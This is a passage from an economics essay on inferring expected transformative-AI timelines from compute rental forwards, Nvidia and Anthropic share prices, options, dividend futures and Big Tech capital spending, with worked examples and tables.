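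The method did reasonably well on the A100. From a rent of about $3.00 in early 2023, it predicts $1.53 three years later, and the actual figure was $1.62. A constant decline at a rate of 25% a year would have given $1.42. The method's prediction for the H100 looks much too low, since specialist providers' list prices still started at about $2 in September 2026. Its stages describe how chips age and don't account for a surge in demand for AI.

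### What the residual says about timelines

If AI becomes able to do much more valuable work, companies will want more computing power, and rents should rise. But AI research also makes models more efficient, and high rents encourage companies to build more data centres. A simple model shows how these forces combine. Suppose each GPU-hour completes n tasks and H hours are available. Customers want A × (cost per task)^(−ε) tasks, where A is the strength of demand and ε measures how much they respond to price. The cost per task is rent/n. Setting the hours that customers need equal to the hours available gives

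rent = n^(1 − 1/ε) × (A/H)^(1/ε).

The table shows what happens to the rent when one quantity doubles and the others stay the same.

| What doubles | Customers respond weakly (ε = 0.5) | Customers respond strongly (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of demand | rises fourfold | rises 41% |
| Chip-hours available | falls 75% | falls 29% |
| Tasks per chip-hour | falls 50% | rises 41% |

More efficient AI lowers compute rental prices if customers already have most of the AI they want, and raises them if the lower cost per task opens up many new uses. SemiAnalysis considers demand relatively inelastic for now, because users get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools. If so, a large algorithmic advance could lower rental prices even though it might bring transformative AI closer.

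Forward prices for AI output would help separate efficiency from demand. *TokenBank* (2026) proposes cash-settled forwards on the prices AI companies charge for access to their models, and *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) proposes a commodity market in AI-generated text, graded by quality. If the forward price of a fixed amount of output fell by 90% while the forward rent on a chip stayed the same, traders would probably be expecting each chip to produce about ten times as much. They might also be expecting thinner profit margins, and output prices include hidden costs. In *The Graded Kilobyte*'s design, for instance, sellers include the cost of a model's unseen reasoning in the rate they charge.

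An analyst who nevertheless attributes the whole residual to transformative AI has to know how it will affect rents before using them to estimate when it will arrive. In the earlier example, the H100's forward price was $1.50, which is $0.64 more than the $0.86 that obsolescence alone gave. If transformative AI would raise the rent to $20, the gap implies that traders see a 3% chance of it arriving within three years. If it would raise the rent to only $5, the implied chance is 16%. If it came with so many chips or such efficient software that the rent fell below $0.86, no probability would explain the gap.

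The rise in rents in early 2026 also has plenty of ordinary explanations. SemiAnalysis links it to coding agents, AI-generated images and video, and new funding for AI labs. Memory chips had also become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. That restricts the supply of computing power and raises rents whatever happens to AI. The CFTC's request quotes Bandi (2026), *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, on how the rent reflects both the costs of chips and energy and the value of AI work. Bandi estimates that the computing power installed at the end of 2025 already provided services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US output. A market of that size can have large shortages without growth of 30% a year.

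The risk premium could put futures prices above or below the rent people expect. Neoclouds, and the lenders who hold their chips as collateral, want protection against falling rents, while AI start-ups without long contracts want protection against rising ones. Chips earn rent for years and start-ups rarely plan that far ahead, so the most distant contracts may have more natural sellers than buyers, as Kiesel found for electricity. That would push the 36-month price below the expected rent. The risk of sudden shortages raises futures prices, because customers will pay to avoid a spike. Nobody can yet estimate which effect is larger, because there is no record of actual futures prices.

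Futures also reveal nothing about extinction, because neither side cares about a settlement that nobody is alive to collect.

The contracts also cover only a few years. If CME's start trading in early 2027, the longest will settle in early 2030. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 might expect rents before 2030 to be high, low or ordinary, depending on how much useful AI comes first. Contracts for distant months will probably trade rarely, as they do for copper and electricity. By 2030 the H100 will also be an old chip that may do only undemanding work. *AI Token Futures Market* notes that new generations arrive every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind even a 12-month contract can be outdated by the time the contract ends.

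A contract on a standard amount of computing, whatever chip provides it, would not age in the same way. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* describes one such unit, equal to an hour of an H100's work at standard precision, with fixed conversion rates for other chips. The fixed rates are a weakness, since the B200 and H100 rents above are far from proportional to the chips' raw speeds. Still, a ten-year forward curve for a unit like this would be among the most useful prices for studying AI timelines. The closest existing contracts are leases of four or five years, and their terms are private.

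## Reading the shares of chip makers and AI companies

CME's planned compute futures would end after three years, but shares in chip makers and AI developers have no expiry date, and those of the largest companies trade in very high volumes. As with land, though, a share has a single price that reflects expectations about every future date and everything else that could happen to the company.

### What a share price contains

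Shareholders receive dividends, and they also gain when a company spends its profits on buying back its own shares. By the pricing equation, a share is worth the sum of these payouts, each weighted by the discount factor for the future in which it arrives:

price = E[M₁ × payout₁] + E[M₂ × payout₂] + E[M₃ × payout₃] + …

Here M₁ is the discount factor for next year, M₂ for the year after, and so on. If payouts grow at a steady rate g and investors discount them at r, the sum is next year's payout divided by (r − g), the same formula as for land. With a payout of $10 next year, growth of 5% and a discount rate of 10%, the share is worth $200.

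A price of about $400 could have several causes. The company's profits might be twice as large, so that payouts start at $20. Investors might discount at 7.5% instead of 10%. They might pay a hedging premium because the payouts come mostly in futures where they are poor and value a dollar twice as much as usual. Or the profits might come earlier, since at a 10% discount rate, money that arrives seven years sooner is worth almost twice as much. Only the last cause is directly about timing, and the price alone does not show which cause is responsible.

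### Two futures and one price

Suppose a company is worth $5 trillion and would be worth $3 trillion if investors ruled out transformative AI. Let p be the probability of transformative AI and V the company's value if it arrives. Then

5 = p × V + (1 − p) × 3, so p = 2 / (V − 3).

If V is $23 trillion, p is 10%, and if V is $7 trillion, p is 50%. Investors would therefore pay the same $5 trillion for the company whether they thought transformative AI was unlikely but would make the company far more valuable, or thought it was as likely as not but would raise the company's value much less.

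V is a risk-adjusted present value, so it already includes the date of AI's arrival and the discount factor. At a discount rate of 10%, $23 trillion today could mean a company worth about $60 trillion when AI arrives in ten years. If investors expected to be rich by then and valued a dollar at a third of its usual worth, the company would have to be worth about $180 trillion.

A company's value has no upper limit, so a high share price is compatible with an arbitrarily small probability of arrival if V is large enough. A given rise in a bond's yield, by contrast, requires some minimum probability. The $3 trillion value without transformative AI is also a guess. If it were $4 trillion, the two probabilities would fall to about 5% and 33%.

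### Nvidia in reverse

A reverse valuation works backward from a company's price to the profits that would justify it. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. At that rate, it would earn $261 billion a year. The company was worth about $4 trillion on 23 November, according to *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026). That is only 15 times its annualized profit.

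Ten-year Treasuries yielded 5.01% on 4 December, as reported in Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Adding five points for the risk of shares gives a discount rate of about 10%. If all profits eventually reach shareholders, then

4,000 = 261 / (0.10 − g),

and g is about 3.5%. Nvidia's profits would have to grow by 3.5% a year forever, or a little over 1% after expected inflation. This is a remarkably modest requirement for a company whose profits have just doubled.

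It becomes harder to meet if some profits don't reach shareholders. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion in the quarter, 43% of its profit. If it wasted the rest, payouts would have to grow by 7.2% a year. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But that quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. The outlook also implies a gross margin of 71% to 72%, down from 74.8%.

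The price could mean that investors expect Nvidia to keep its present profits and grow with the economy, or that they expect its profits to collapse when the data-centre boom ends unless transformative AI arrives. The table shows how likely transformative AI would have to be for Nvidia to be worth $4 trillion, under three assumptions about what happens if it doesn't arrive.

| Without transformative AI | Value | If AI makes Nvidia worth $10 trillion | If AI makes Nvidia worth $20 trillion |
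|---|---|---|---|
| Profits grow by 3.5% a year | $4.0 trillion | 0% | 0% |
| Profits stay at $261 billion | $2.6 trillion | 19% | 8% |
| Three more years at $261 billion, then $100 billion growing by 4% | $1.9 trillion | 26% | 12% |

Optimism about a company's ordinary business lowers the probability of transformative AI implied by its share price. To estimate that probability from Nvidia's price, an analyst first has to forecast the chip market in a world where AI disappoints, and nobody can check that forecast.

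The price also moves for reasons that have little to do with AI. Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) reports that Nvidia was worth close to $6 trillion in early October, although its valuation was near multi-year lows. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal matter on 12 November, and by 20 November the company was worth about $3 trillion. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, the shares rose 31% in a day.

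On the assumptions in the table's last row, with $20 trillion as the value if AI arrives, these prices imply a probability of 23% in early October, 6% on 20 November and 12% three days later. Investors obviously did not double their estimate of transformative AI because Huang was reinstated. Hong notes that the Nasdaq 100 index rose 6.8% on the same day, so some of the movement reflected wider feeling about technology shares, although Nvidia itself makes up a good part of that index. In December Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing because of "material weaknesses" in its internal controls (MarketWatch, *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026), which gave investors another reason to sell. With this much noise, it is unsurprising that Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response of Nvidia's shares to model releases.

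### From AI's arrival to a company's profit

An investor who knew the date of transformative AI would still not know what Nvidia will earn. Several things stand between the two:

value to shareholders = value that AI creates × chip makers' share × company's share of chip sales × share left after tax.

Suppose AI creates $200 trillion of value in today's risk-adjusted money, and chip makers capture 18% of it. A company with 80% of chip sales that pays 20% in tax is then worth about $23 trillion. If rivals cut its share of sales to 25%, it is worth about $7 trillion. These are nearly the same two values as in the earlier example, but here the technology and its date are the same in both cases and only the competition differs.

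New chip designs particularly threaten Nvidia's profits because AI that can transform the economy can presumably design chips. Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips. Nvidia's advantage in design might therefore shrink at about the time demand for computing explodes, and the profits could go to chip factories, power companies or customers.

Taxation and nationalisation also become more likely as AI becomes more powerful. A government facing mass unemployment would look to tax AI profits, and one that saw AI as decisive in war might nationalise the companies. If investors see a 40% chance that the state will buy the company at half its value, they should reduce V by 20%. In the example, V falls from $23 trillion to $18.4 trillion, and the same share price implies a 13% chance of transformative AI instead of 10%.

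Government limits on training are different because they may delay AI itself. If a government restricted the largest training runs, chip makers would sell less and transformative AI would probably come later, so an analyst would be right to read a fall in their shares as a sign of a longer timeline. But a limit that applies only in some countries, or only to sales abroad, can reduce a company's profit without changing the date much. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its outlook, according to secwatch.observer. A developer that was already ahead might even gain from a rule that stopped its rivals from catching up.

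### What Anthropic's listing adds

Until recently, investors who wanted to bet on AI through the stock market mostly had to buy chip makers or giant companies that also sell advertising, software or groceries. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million at $83 each. The Associated Press valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

Anthropic's business is closer to AI itself than Nvidia's is, so if AI becomes much more valuable while chips become cheap, Anthropic should benefit and Nvidia may not. But Anthropic's share price also depends on competition. On 4 December, after reports that its rival OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, Nvidia fell almost 8% while Anthropic rose more than 4% to a record, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻. These moves look like a reaction to news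 about which developer is winning customers, and perhaps about how many chips OpenAI can afford. It would be hard to infer a change in timelines from them, because the two shares moved in opposite directions.

The offering also put only about 5% of Anthropic's shares in public hands, since a first-day rise of 17% to $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares in total. When few shares are available and betting against them is difficult, the most optimistic buyers can set the price. A few weeks of trading is also too short a record for an event study. In a few years, Anthropic's share price may be one of the better sources on what investors think AI developers will earn, but for now it mostly shows that some investors expect very high earnings.

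### AI shares as insurance

Investors may pay high prices for AI shares because they want insurance, rather than because they expect high profits. Chen (2026) examines this possibility in *Hedging the Singularity*. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, designed an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from them. Chen warns in the preface that a proposition about when households would want to block AI is wrong as written. The results about share prices do not depend on that proposition.

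In the model, a typical household owns public shares and depends on wages. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If one occurs, total consumption jumps by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. The gains go to the owners of private AI companies, or of companies that do not exist yet, whose shares the household cannot buy.

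Public AI shares are a partial substitute. They pay 15% of all dividends at first and 32% after one singularity. Total dividends also grow, so those on AI shares rise to 3.2 times their earlier level, while those on other shares rise by only 20%. The household is strongly averse to risk (γ is 4), so when its consumption falls by a quarter, it values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before (0.75⁻⁴). AI shares therefore pay out most when the household most needs money, so it will pay a lot for them.

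The table gives the model's ratio of share price to yearly dividend.

| Chance of a singularity each year | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If transformative AI has a 1% chance of arriving each year and poses no risk of extinction, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. Extinction risk narrows the gap because nobody would survive to collect on the insurance that AI shares provide.

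Part of the gap reflects faster dividend growth. If the household valued a dollar equally before and after a singularity, the same equations would give ratios of about 11.8 for AI shares and 9.7 for the others. More than half of the AI shares' price in the 1% case therefore pays for insurance. An analyst who saw a ratio of 26.5 and ignored the insurance motive would infer a singularity risk of a little over 5% a year, about five times what investors in the model believe.

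The size of the premium depends heavily on how bad the singularity is for investors. In a larger singularity, where output grows tenfold and the household's consumption halves, the price of AI shares is infinite even at a yearly chance of 0.5%. Possible future payouts are worth so much that their sum grows without limit, which suggests that the model exaggerates at the extremes. If the government taxed AI owners and passed some of the money to households, households would have less to fear and would pay less for AI shares. Higher taxes on AI could therefore lower these prices even if they didn't reduce the companies' dividends.

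It isn't clear how many real investors think this way. Chen points to the Nasdaq index, which has risen about 50% relative to the S&P 500 since 2015, but admits that the Nasdaq contains much besides AI and that some of the gain reflects earnings growth. Price-dividend ratios are also hard to apply to a company like Nvidia. Its dividend is only $1 a year per share, which makes the ratio about 165, but most of its payouts are buybacks, and including them lowers the ratio to about 36. The insurance motive also implies that investors accept lower average returns on AI shares in exchange for protection. So far those shares have returned far more than the market, although a decade of good surprises could have raised returns even if expected returns were low.

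The premium on shares like Nvidia's exists because households cannot buy shares in the private companies that would displace them. If those companies sell shares to the public, households can insure themselves more fully, so the premium should shrink. Anthropic's listing changes this only slightly, because it offers about 5% of one company.

### Technological revolutions

The financial economists Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offered a different account of why shares in a new technology become expensive. In their 2009 model, nobody knows at first how productive the technology is, and everyone learns by watching it. The payout formula can illustrate this idea.

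Suppose a company will pay out $1 next year and investors discount at 10%. If they know that payouts will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either $12.50 or $50, an average of $31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but the uncertainty raises the price by more than half, because shareholders gain more from the good outcome than they lose from the bad one.

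While the technology is a small part of the economy, its failure would hurt only its shareholders, who can spread that risk by holding other shares. If it starts to take over the economy, everyone's income depends on how productive it turns out to be, so investors require a higher return. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, cites this argument from Pástor and Veronesi as a reason to expect markets to price AI risk. If the discount rate rises from 10% to 12%, the share in the example is worth either $10 or $25, an average of $17.50. Its price falls by 44% without any bad news about the technology.

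Prices in the model therefore rise and then crash. This looks like a bubble in hindsight, although investors behaved sensibly throughout and could not have predicted the crash. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with this in the spread of American railways before the Civil War and of the internet around 2000.

A sharp fall in AI shares is ambiguous evidence about timelines, because it could mean that investors have lost faith in AI or that they now expect it to spread through the whole economy. In Chen's model, by contrast, AI shares become more expensive as a singularity becomes more likely. The two models differ mainly in who gets rich. Pástor and Veronesi's investors share in the technology's success, so AI shares pay most when investors need money least. The household in Chen's model loses out, and AI shares protect it against that loss. This is the same uncertainty about k,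 the relative value of a dollar after AI arrives, that made bond yields ambiguous.

### The bubble argument

Many people think AI shares are simply too expensive. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, divide a price into two parts,

price = fundamental value + bubble,

where the fundamental value is the discounted value of future payouts and the bubble is whatever people pay only because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Even sensible investors might hold a bubble if it grows fast enough. Suppose they require a return of 10% and see a 10% chance each year that the bubble bursts. Like gold under the threat of an auction, it then has to grow faster for as long as nothing happens, in this case by 1.10/0.90 − 1, or 22% a year.

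A bubble reflects what buyers expect other buyers to pay, so it carries no information about when AI will arrive. In the earlier example, if $1 trillion of the company's $5 trillion value were a bubble, only $1 trillion could be attributed to transformative AI, and the probability would fall from 10% to 5%.

Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They considered the big public infrastructure companies fairly well supported by revenue and profit. They were more worried about private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They also cited research by Robin Greenwood and others finding that industries whose shares have risen very fast are more likely to crash, but do not on average earn lower returns afterwards. One would expect this if some booms are bubbles and others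 are justified.

Nvidia's valuation supports the distinction up to a point. Its shares trade at fifteen times profits, far below the multiples of internet companies in 1999. But those profits come from customers who are spending on data centres before they know what they will earn, and some of those customers depend on investors for the money. If there is a bubble, it may be in Nvidia's profits rather than in the multiple that investors pay for them. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and it would still have to honour them if demand fell. The Associated Press describes the same worry among investors on 4 December, when shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell 12% in a day.

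Statistical tests for bubbles do not settle the argument. Some check whether a price is growing explosively, others whether it has drifted away from an estimate of fundamental value. But a price can grow explosively because expected profits do, and the estimate of fundamental value may leave out the chance of transformative AI. An analyst who calculated Nvidia's value without that chance and called the remainder a bubble would discard the part of the price that could indicate when transformative AI will arrive.

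### Long-dated options

A share price reflects an average over all possible futures, while option prices can show how likely investors think different outcomes are. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a given date. It pays off only if the share ends up above the strike, so options with high strikes are bets on extreme success.

In the two-state example, the share price is the same whether the company has a 10% chance of being worth $23 trillion or a 50% chance of being worth $7 trillion, but an option price can distinguish the two cases. Imagine an option to buy the whole company for $10 trillion, which expires after investors have learned whether transformative AI is coming. Leaving aside interest and risk, the option is worth 10% × (23 − 10) = $1.3 trillion in the first case. It is worth nothing in the second, because the company would not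 be worth more than $10 trillion in either state.

An analyst can recover a whole probability distribution for a future share price from options at many strikes. Nvidia closed at $166.19 on 12 November (Mawson 2026, *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*). Suppose two-year calls cost $11.40 at a strike of $400 and $10.80 at a strike of $410 (invented prices). Buying the first and selling the second costs 60 cents and returns $10 if the share ends above $410, nothing if it ends below $400, and an amount in between otherwise. This is roughly a bet that costs 6 cents for each dollar it could pay. Adjusting for two years' interest at 5% gives a 6.6% chance that Nvidia will end above about $405, a price that would value the company at almost $10 trillion.

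Repeating this with every neighbouring pair of strikes gives the full curve. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that, with interest at r and T years to expiry,

risk-neutral density at K = e^(rT) × (second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike K).

The 6.6% is a risk-neutral probability, so investors' true belief would be higher if an Nvidia worth $10 trillion meant everybody was rich, and lower if they were buying insurance against losing their jobs.

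Expiry dates are a bigger limitation. Exchange-traded options on single American companies generally run for two to three years, and those on the S&P 500 for about five, with little trading at the longest dates, though banks will sell longer ones privately. A three-year option on Nvidia can reflect transformative AI in 2035, because the share would jump as soon as investors became convinced it was coming. But the option also reflects every other reason for the share to move, and in November one of those reasons moved it by 31% in a day. Few strikes are available far above the current price, and the gap between buying and selling prices there is wide, so the part of the price distribution implied by option prices that matters most for transformative AI is also the least reliable.

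### Dividend futures

Dividend futures provide the only share-based prices tied to payouts in a particular year. A 2032 contract on the S&P 500 settles in cash at the total dividends that companies in the index pay that year, scaled to the index. Contracts for successive years price each year's dividends separately, much as zero-coupon bonds price each payment on a long loan.

Suppose dividends are 80 index points today and traders expect ordinary growth to bring them to 106 in 2032. Traders also see a 20% chance that transformative AI will have raised dividends to three times that level, or 318, by then. The expected dividend is 0.8 × 106 + 0.2 × 318, or about 148. If a dollar is worth the same in both futures, the 2032 contract costs 148. If a dollar is worth only a third as much after AI arrives, the risk-neutral probability falls from 20% to 7.7% and the contract costs about 122. In either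 case, if the 2031 contract cost 101, the noticeable jump in price between the two years would show when traders expected AI profits to reach shareholders.

CME lists yearly contracts on S&P 500 dividends for about ten years ahead, and the German exchange Eurex does the same for the largest companies in the euro area. Most trading is in the contracts for the first few years. Contracts on the dividends of individual companies are mainly European and extend about five years ahead.

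The main weakness of dividend futures is that dividends are a poor measure of AI profits. Nvidia pays a dividend of 25 cents a share each quarter, which comes to about $6 billion, or 9% of its profit. Most of the rest goes into buybacks and investment, which dividend futures don't track. A company that expected transformative AI might well cut its dividend to build more data centres, and the prices of futures for the years before it arrived would then fall. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that traders expect nothing unusual before the late 2030s. A steep rise starting in a particular year would be much more informative.

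### Is AI risk priced across shares?

Comparing companies is another way to look for beliefs about AI. If investors care about an AI risk, shares exposed to it should earn a risk premium, and shares that protect against it should earn less than others. Shen tested this using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk published from 2016 to 2025.

A statistical model sorted the articles into 18 topics, and Shen kept the 14 that clearly concerned AI risk. Shen matched these to the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. Four categories had enough matching coverage to track daily: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For each category, Shen measured how much more news appeared than expected from the previous day's coverage. Shen then used daily returns over three months to estimate how strongly each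 share price responded to these surprises.

Every month, Shen sorted shares into five groups by their response and compared the next month's returns of the most and least responsive groups. Only misinformation made a clear difference. Shares that rose most on such news later earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more (roughly 6% to 7% a year) than those that rose least, after adjusting for standard influences such as company size and recent performance. The unadjusted difference was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant. In a second test of all four responses together, misinformation was significantly related to returns in all 30 versions.

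The label "misinformation" is somewhat misleading, because the measure comes from a single topic that covers elections, politics and regulation. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen interprets surprises in the measure as signs that AI policy is becoming clearer. On this reading, investors want compensation for holding companies that suffer when the rules are uncertain. The result also holds in the period before ChatGPT, so it probably has little to do with transformative AI.

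Even the policy reading calls for caution. If the four categories are independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test by luck is about 19%, although Shen did name misinformation in advance as the most likely candidate. More seriously, by the month when Shen measured returns, the gap in responsiveness between the top and bottom groups had shrunk to about a twentieth of what it was when Shen formed them. It is odd for such a small difference in exposure to produce a large difference in returns.

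Socioeconomic harm, which includes job losses, is the category closest to Chen's insurance argument. If investors buy some shares as protection against job losses, shares that rise on news of job losses should earn less. Shen found no significant difference in returns. But the category also covers data centres' use of electricity and water, which accounted for many of its largest peaks in 2024 and 2025. News about power demand and news about unemployment may affect companies differently, so the test could easily miss an insurance premium.

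None of the topics matched the category for failures of AI systems, which would include loss of control. Even with better data, comparing share prices would be a poor way to detect whether investors fear extinction. Extinction would make every share worthless, and a risk that lowers all prices in the same proportion leaves no difference between companies to measure.

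## Reading several prices together

Comparing the prices of different kinds of asset can rule out explanations that would fit any one of them alone. For example, if investors fear extinction, share prices should fall and bond yields should rise, so the two together might reveal that fear when share prices alone can't. The comparison doesn't show when investors expect transformative AI, because prices would mostly move in the same directions whether they expected it in 2032 or 2042.

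### Five scenarios

The table shows which way each price is expected to move when news makes a scenario more likely and nothing else changes. A question mark means that theory doesn't clearly predict a direction. If one direction is still more likely, it appears after the question mark.

| Scenario that becomes more likely | Long real yields | Compute forwards, net of obsolescence | Chip shares | Land |
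|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared rapid growth | Up | ? (probably up) | ? | ? |
| Rapid growth captured by owners of capital | ? | ? (probably up) | Up | ? |
| Rising extinction risk | Up | No change | Down | Down |
| Investment boom without transformation | Up | ? (up at first, then down) | Up | Down |
| AI disappointment | ? | Down | Down | ? |

Nine of the twenty cells have question marks, and some of the others depend on assumptions. Chip shares rise in the second row only if chip makers are among the owners who gain. Land prices fall in the fourth row because interest rates rise while most rents do not, although sites suitable for data centres would be an exception.

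The yield cell for AI disappointment is not "down" because higher government borrowing could offset the effects of slower expected growth and lower corporate borrowing. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office assumed for the first time that AI will raise output per worker. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if recent productivity gains prove temporary. That is roughly 0.6% of output a year, which by Laubach's estimate would raise long-term real rates by about 0.15 percentage points. Kung, Lustig and Paron add that Congress tends to use a growth windfall for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003, but feels little pressure to raise taxes when growth disappoints. Bad news about AI may therefore affect the government's finances more than good news does.

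No single column identifies a scenario. Real yields, for example, rise in three rows and could rise in the other two. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) nevertheless takes high long-term yields as a sign that the market expects AI to support faster growth, while PIMCO concludes from the same bond market that AI may be lowering real rates. AllianceBernstein looks at the level of yields and PIMCO mostly at changes around model releases, so both could be describing the data correctly, but neither can establish the cause from yields alone.

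Two prices together narrow down the explanations better than one. If yields and chip shares both rise, neither extinction risk nor disappointment can be the main explanation, because both should lower chip shares. That leaves shared growth, captured growth and an investment boom. Distant real forward rates would help to distinguish an investment boom from the other two, because a boom should raise distant rates much less than near ones.

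The extinction row is the only one without a question mark, but its pattern is easy to confuse with the effects of ordinary news. A larger budget deficit, for example, could also raise real yields, lower share and land prices, and leave compute forwards roughly unchanged. Investors who become more worried about extinction have probably also become more impressed by AI. Two rows would then apply at once, and chip shares could rise or fall.

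### The pattern around model releases

The fall in long real yields around model releases is hard to reconcile with the first row or the fourth. It fits the second row if the people who price bonds expect to lose out. But Nvidia's shares should then have risen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response in those shares, which are volatile. Björkegren found that yields rose after open-weight releases, which would fit the first row, and fell after closed ones, which would fit the second.

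Expected inflation could be added to the comparison. A data-centre construction boom should raise prices in the short run, as companies compete for chips and electricians, and AI should lower them later by making goods cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that around releases that suggested faster progress, the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields, a measure of expected inflation, rose at short maturities and fell at long ones. This matches the predicted pattern, but the rise was statistically insignificant and the fall was only marginally significant at the longest maturities. Real yields also fell most at short maturities, which is the opposite of what heavy borrowing for data centres would cause.

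Neither the dollar's exchange rate nor the volume of Treasury trading showed a strong pattern. Checking more prices can help rule out explanations, but it also makes finding a pattern by chance more likely.

### A Bayesian example

An analyst can combine two signals using Bayes' rule. The analyst assigns each explanation a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed prices if that explanation is true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

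Suppose chip shares rise and long real yields fall over a month. The analyst considers three explanations: the month's main news may have had nothing to do with AI, made shared growth more likely, or made captured growth more likely. The prior odds are 8 to 1 to 1, and all the numbers are invented.

| Main news of the month | Prior odds | Chance that chip shares rise | Chance that yields fall | Product | Updated probability |
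|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to AI | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 75% |
| Shared growth more likely | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 4% |
| Captured growth more likely | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 21% |

These two prices make captured growth almost five times as likely as shared growth, when before the two were equally likely. They raise the total probability that the month brought important AI news only from 20% to 25%. They are therefore much better evidence about who would gain from AI than about whether AI has come closer.

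Even that small increase is too large, because the calculation treats the two signals as independent. When yields fall, investors discount future profits less, so share prices tend to rise whatever the news was. Suppose that in months when yields fall, the chance that chip shares rise is 0.7 after unrelated news, 0.8 after news of shared growth and 0.9 after news of captured growth. (The overall chances in the table can stay the same if chip shares rise less often in other months.) The products become:

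- unrelated news: 8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.80, or 78%
- shared growth: 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 4%
- captured growth: 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, or 18%.

The probability of important AI news is now 22%, so more than half of the apparent evidence for it has disappeared. Captured growth is still about four times as likely as shared growth.

The error grows quickly with more signals. Suppose two other chip makers' shares also rose, and the analyst counts them as two more independent signals with the same chances as the first. The analyst's probability of captured growth then jumps to 40%. If the three shares always move together, the other two add no information, and the probability should still be 18%.

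### What companies spend

Unlike prices, which reflect what investors believe, capital spending reflects what managers believe, or at least what they are willing to bet on. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify that spending.

They use the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, or about 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of roughly 1.5% in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The 2027 estimate of $1,090 billion is based on leases, customer contracts and other commitments, because none of the five companies had given formal guidance for that year.

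The model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Output in each is

output = z^(1−α) × K^α,

where K is capital, z is productivity and α, the weight on capital, is one-third. Companies invest until another dollar of capital earns just enough to cover the return investors require (15% a year for AI) and depreciation (25%). Under these assumptions, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity. If companies want 2.7 times as much capital, they must believe that productivity is 2.7 times as high.

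To find the multiple, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the companies then had 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Let m be the multiple they want. In the model, they reach the new level in 2024 and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years, so total spending from 2024 to 2027 is

2,452 = 620 × (m − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m.

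This gives an m of about 2.7. The required return doesn't affect m, but depreciation and timing do. With depreciation of 15%, m falls to 2.2. In slides on the paper, Wachter and Wachter estimate that m would be 3.4 to 5.0 if most of the catching up came at the end of the period, as the actual spending did.

Because the AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom, multiplying its productivity by 2.7 adds only about 5% to the whole economy by 2030. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

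| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Addition to total output by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

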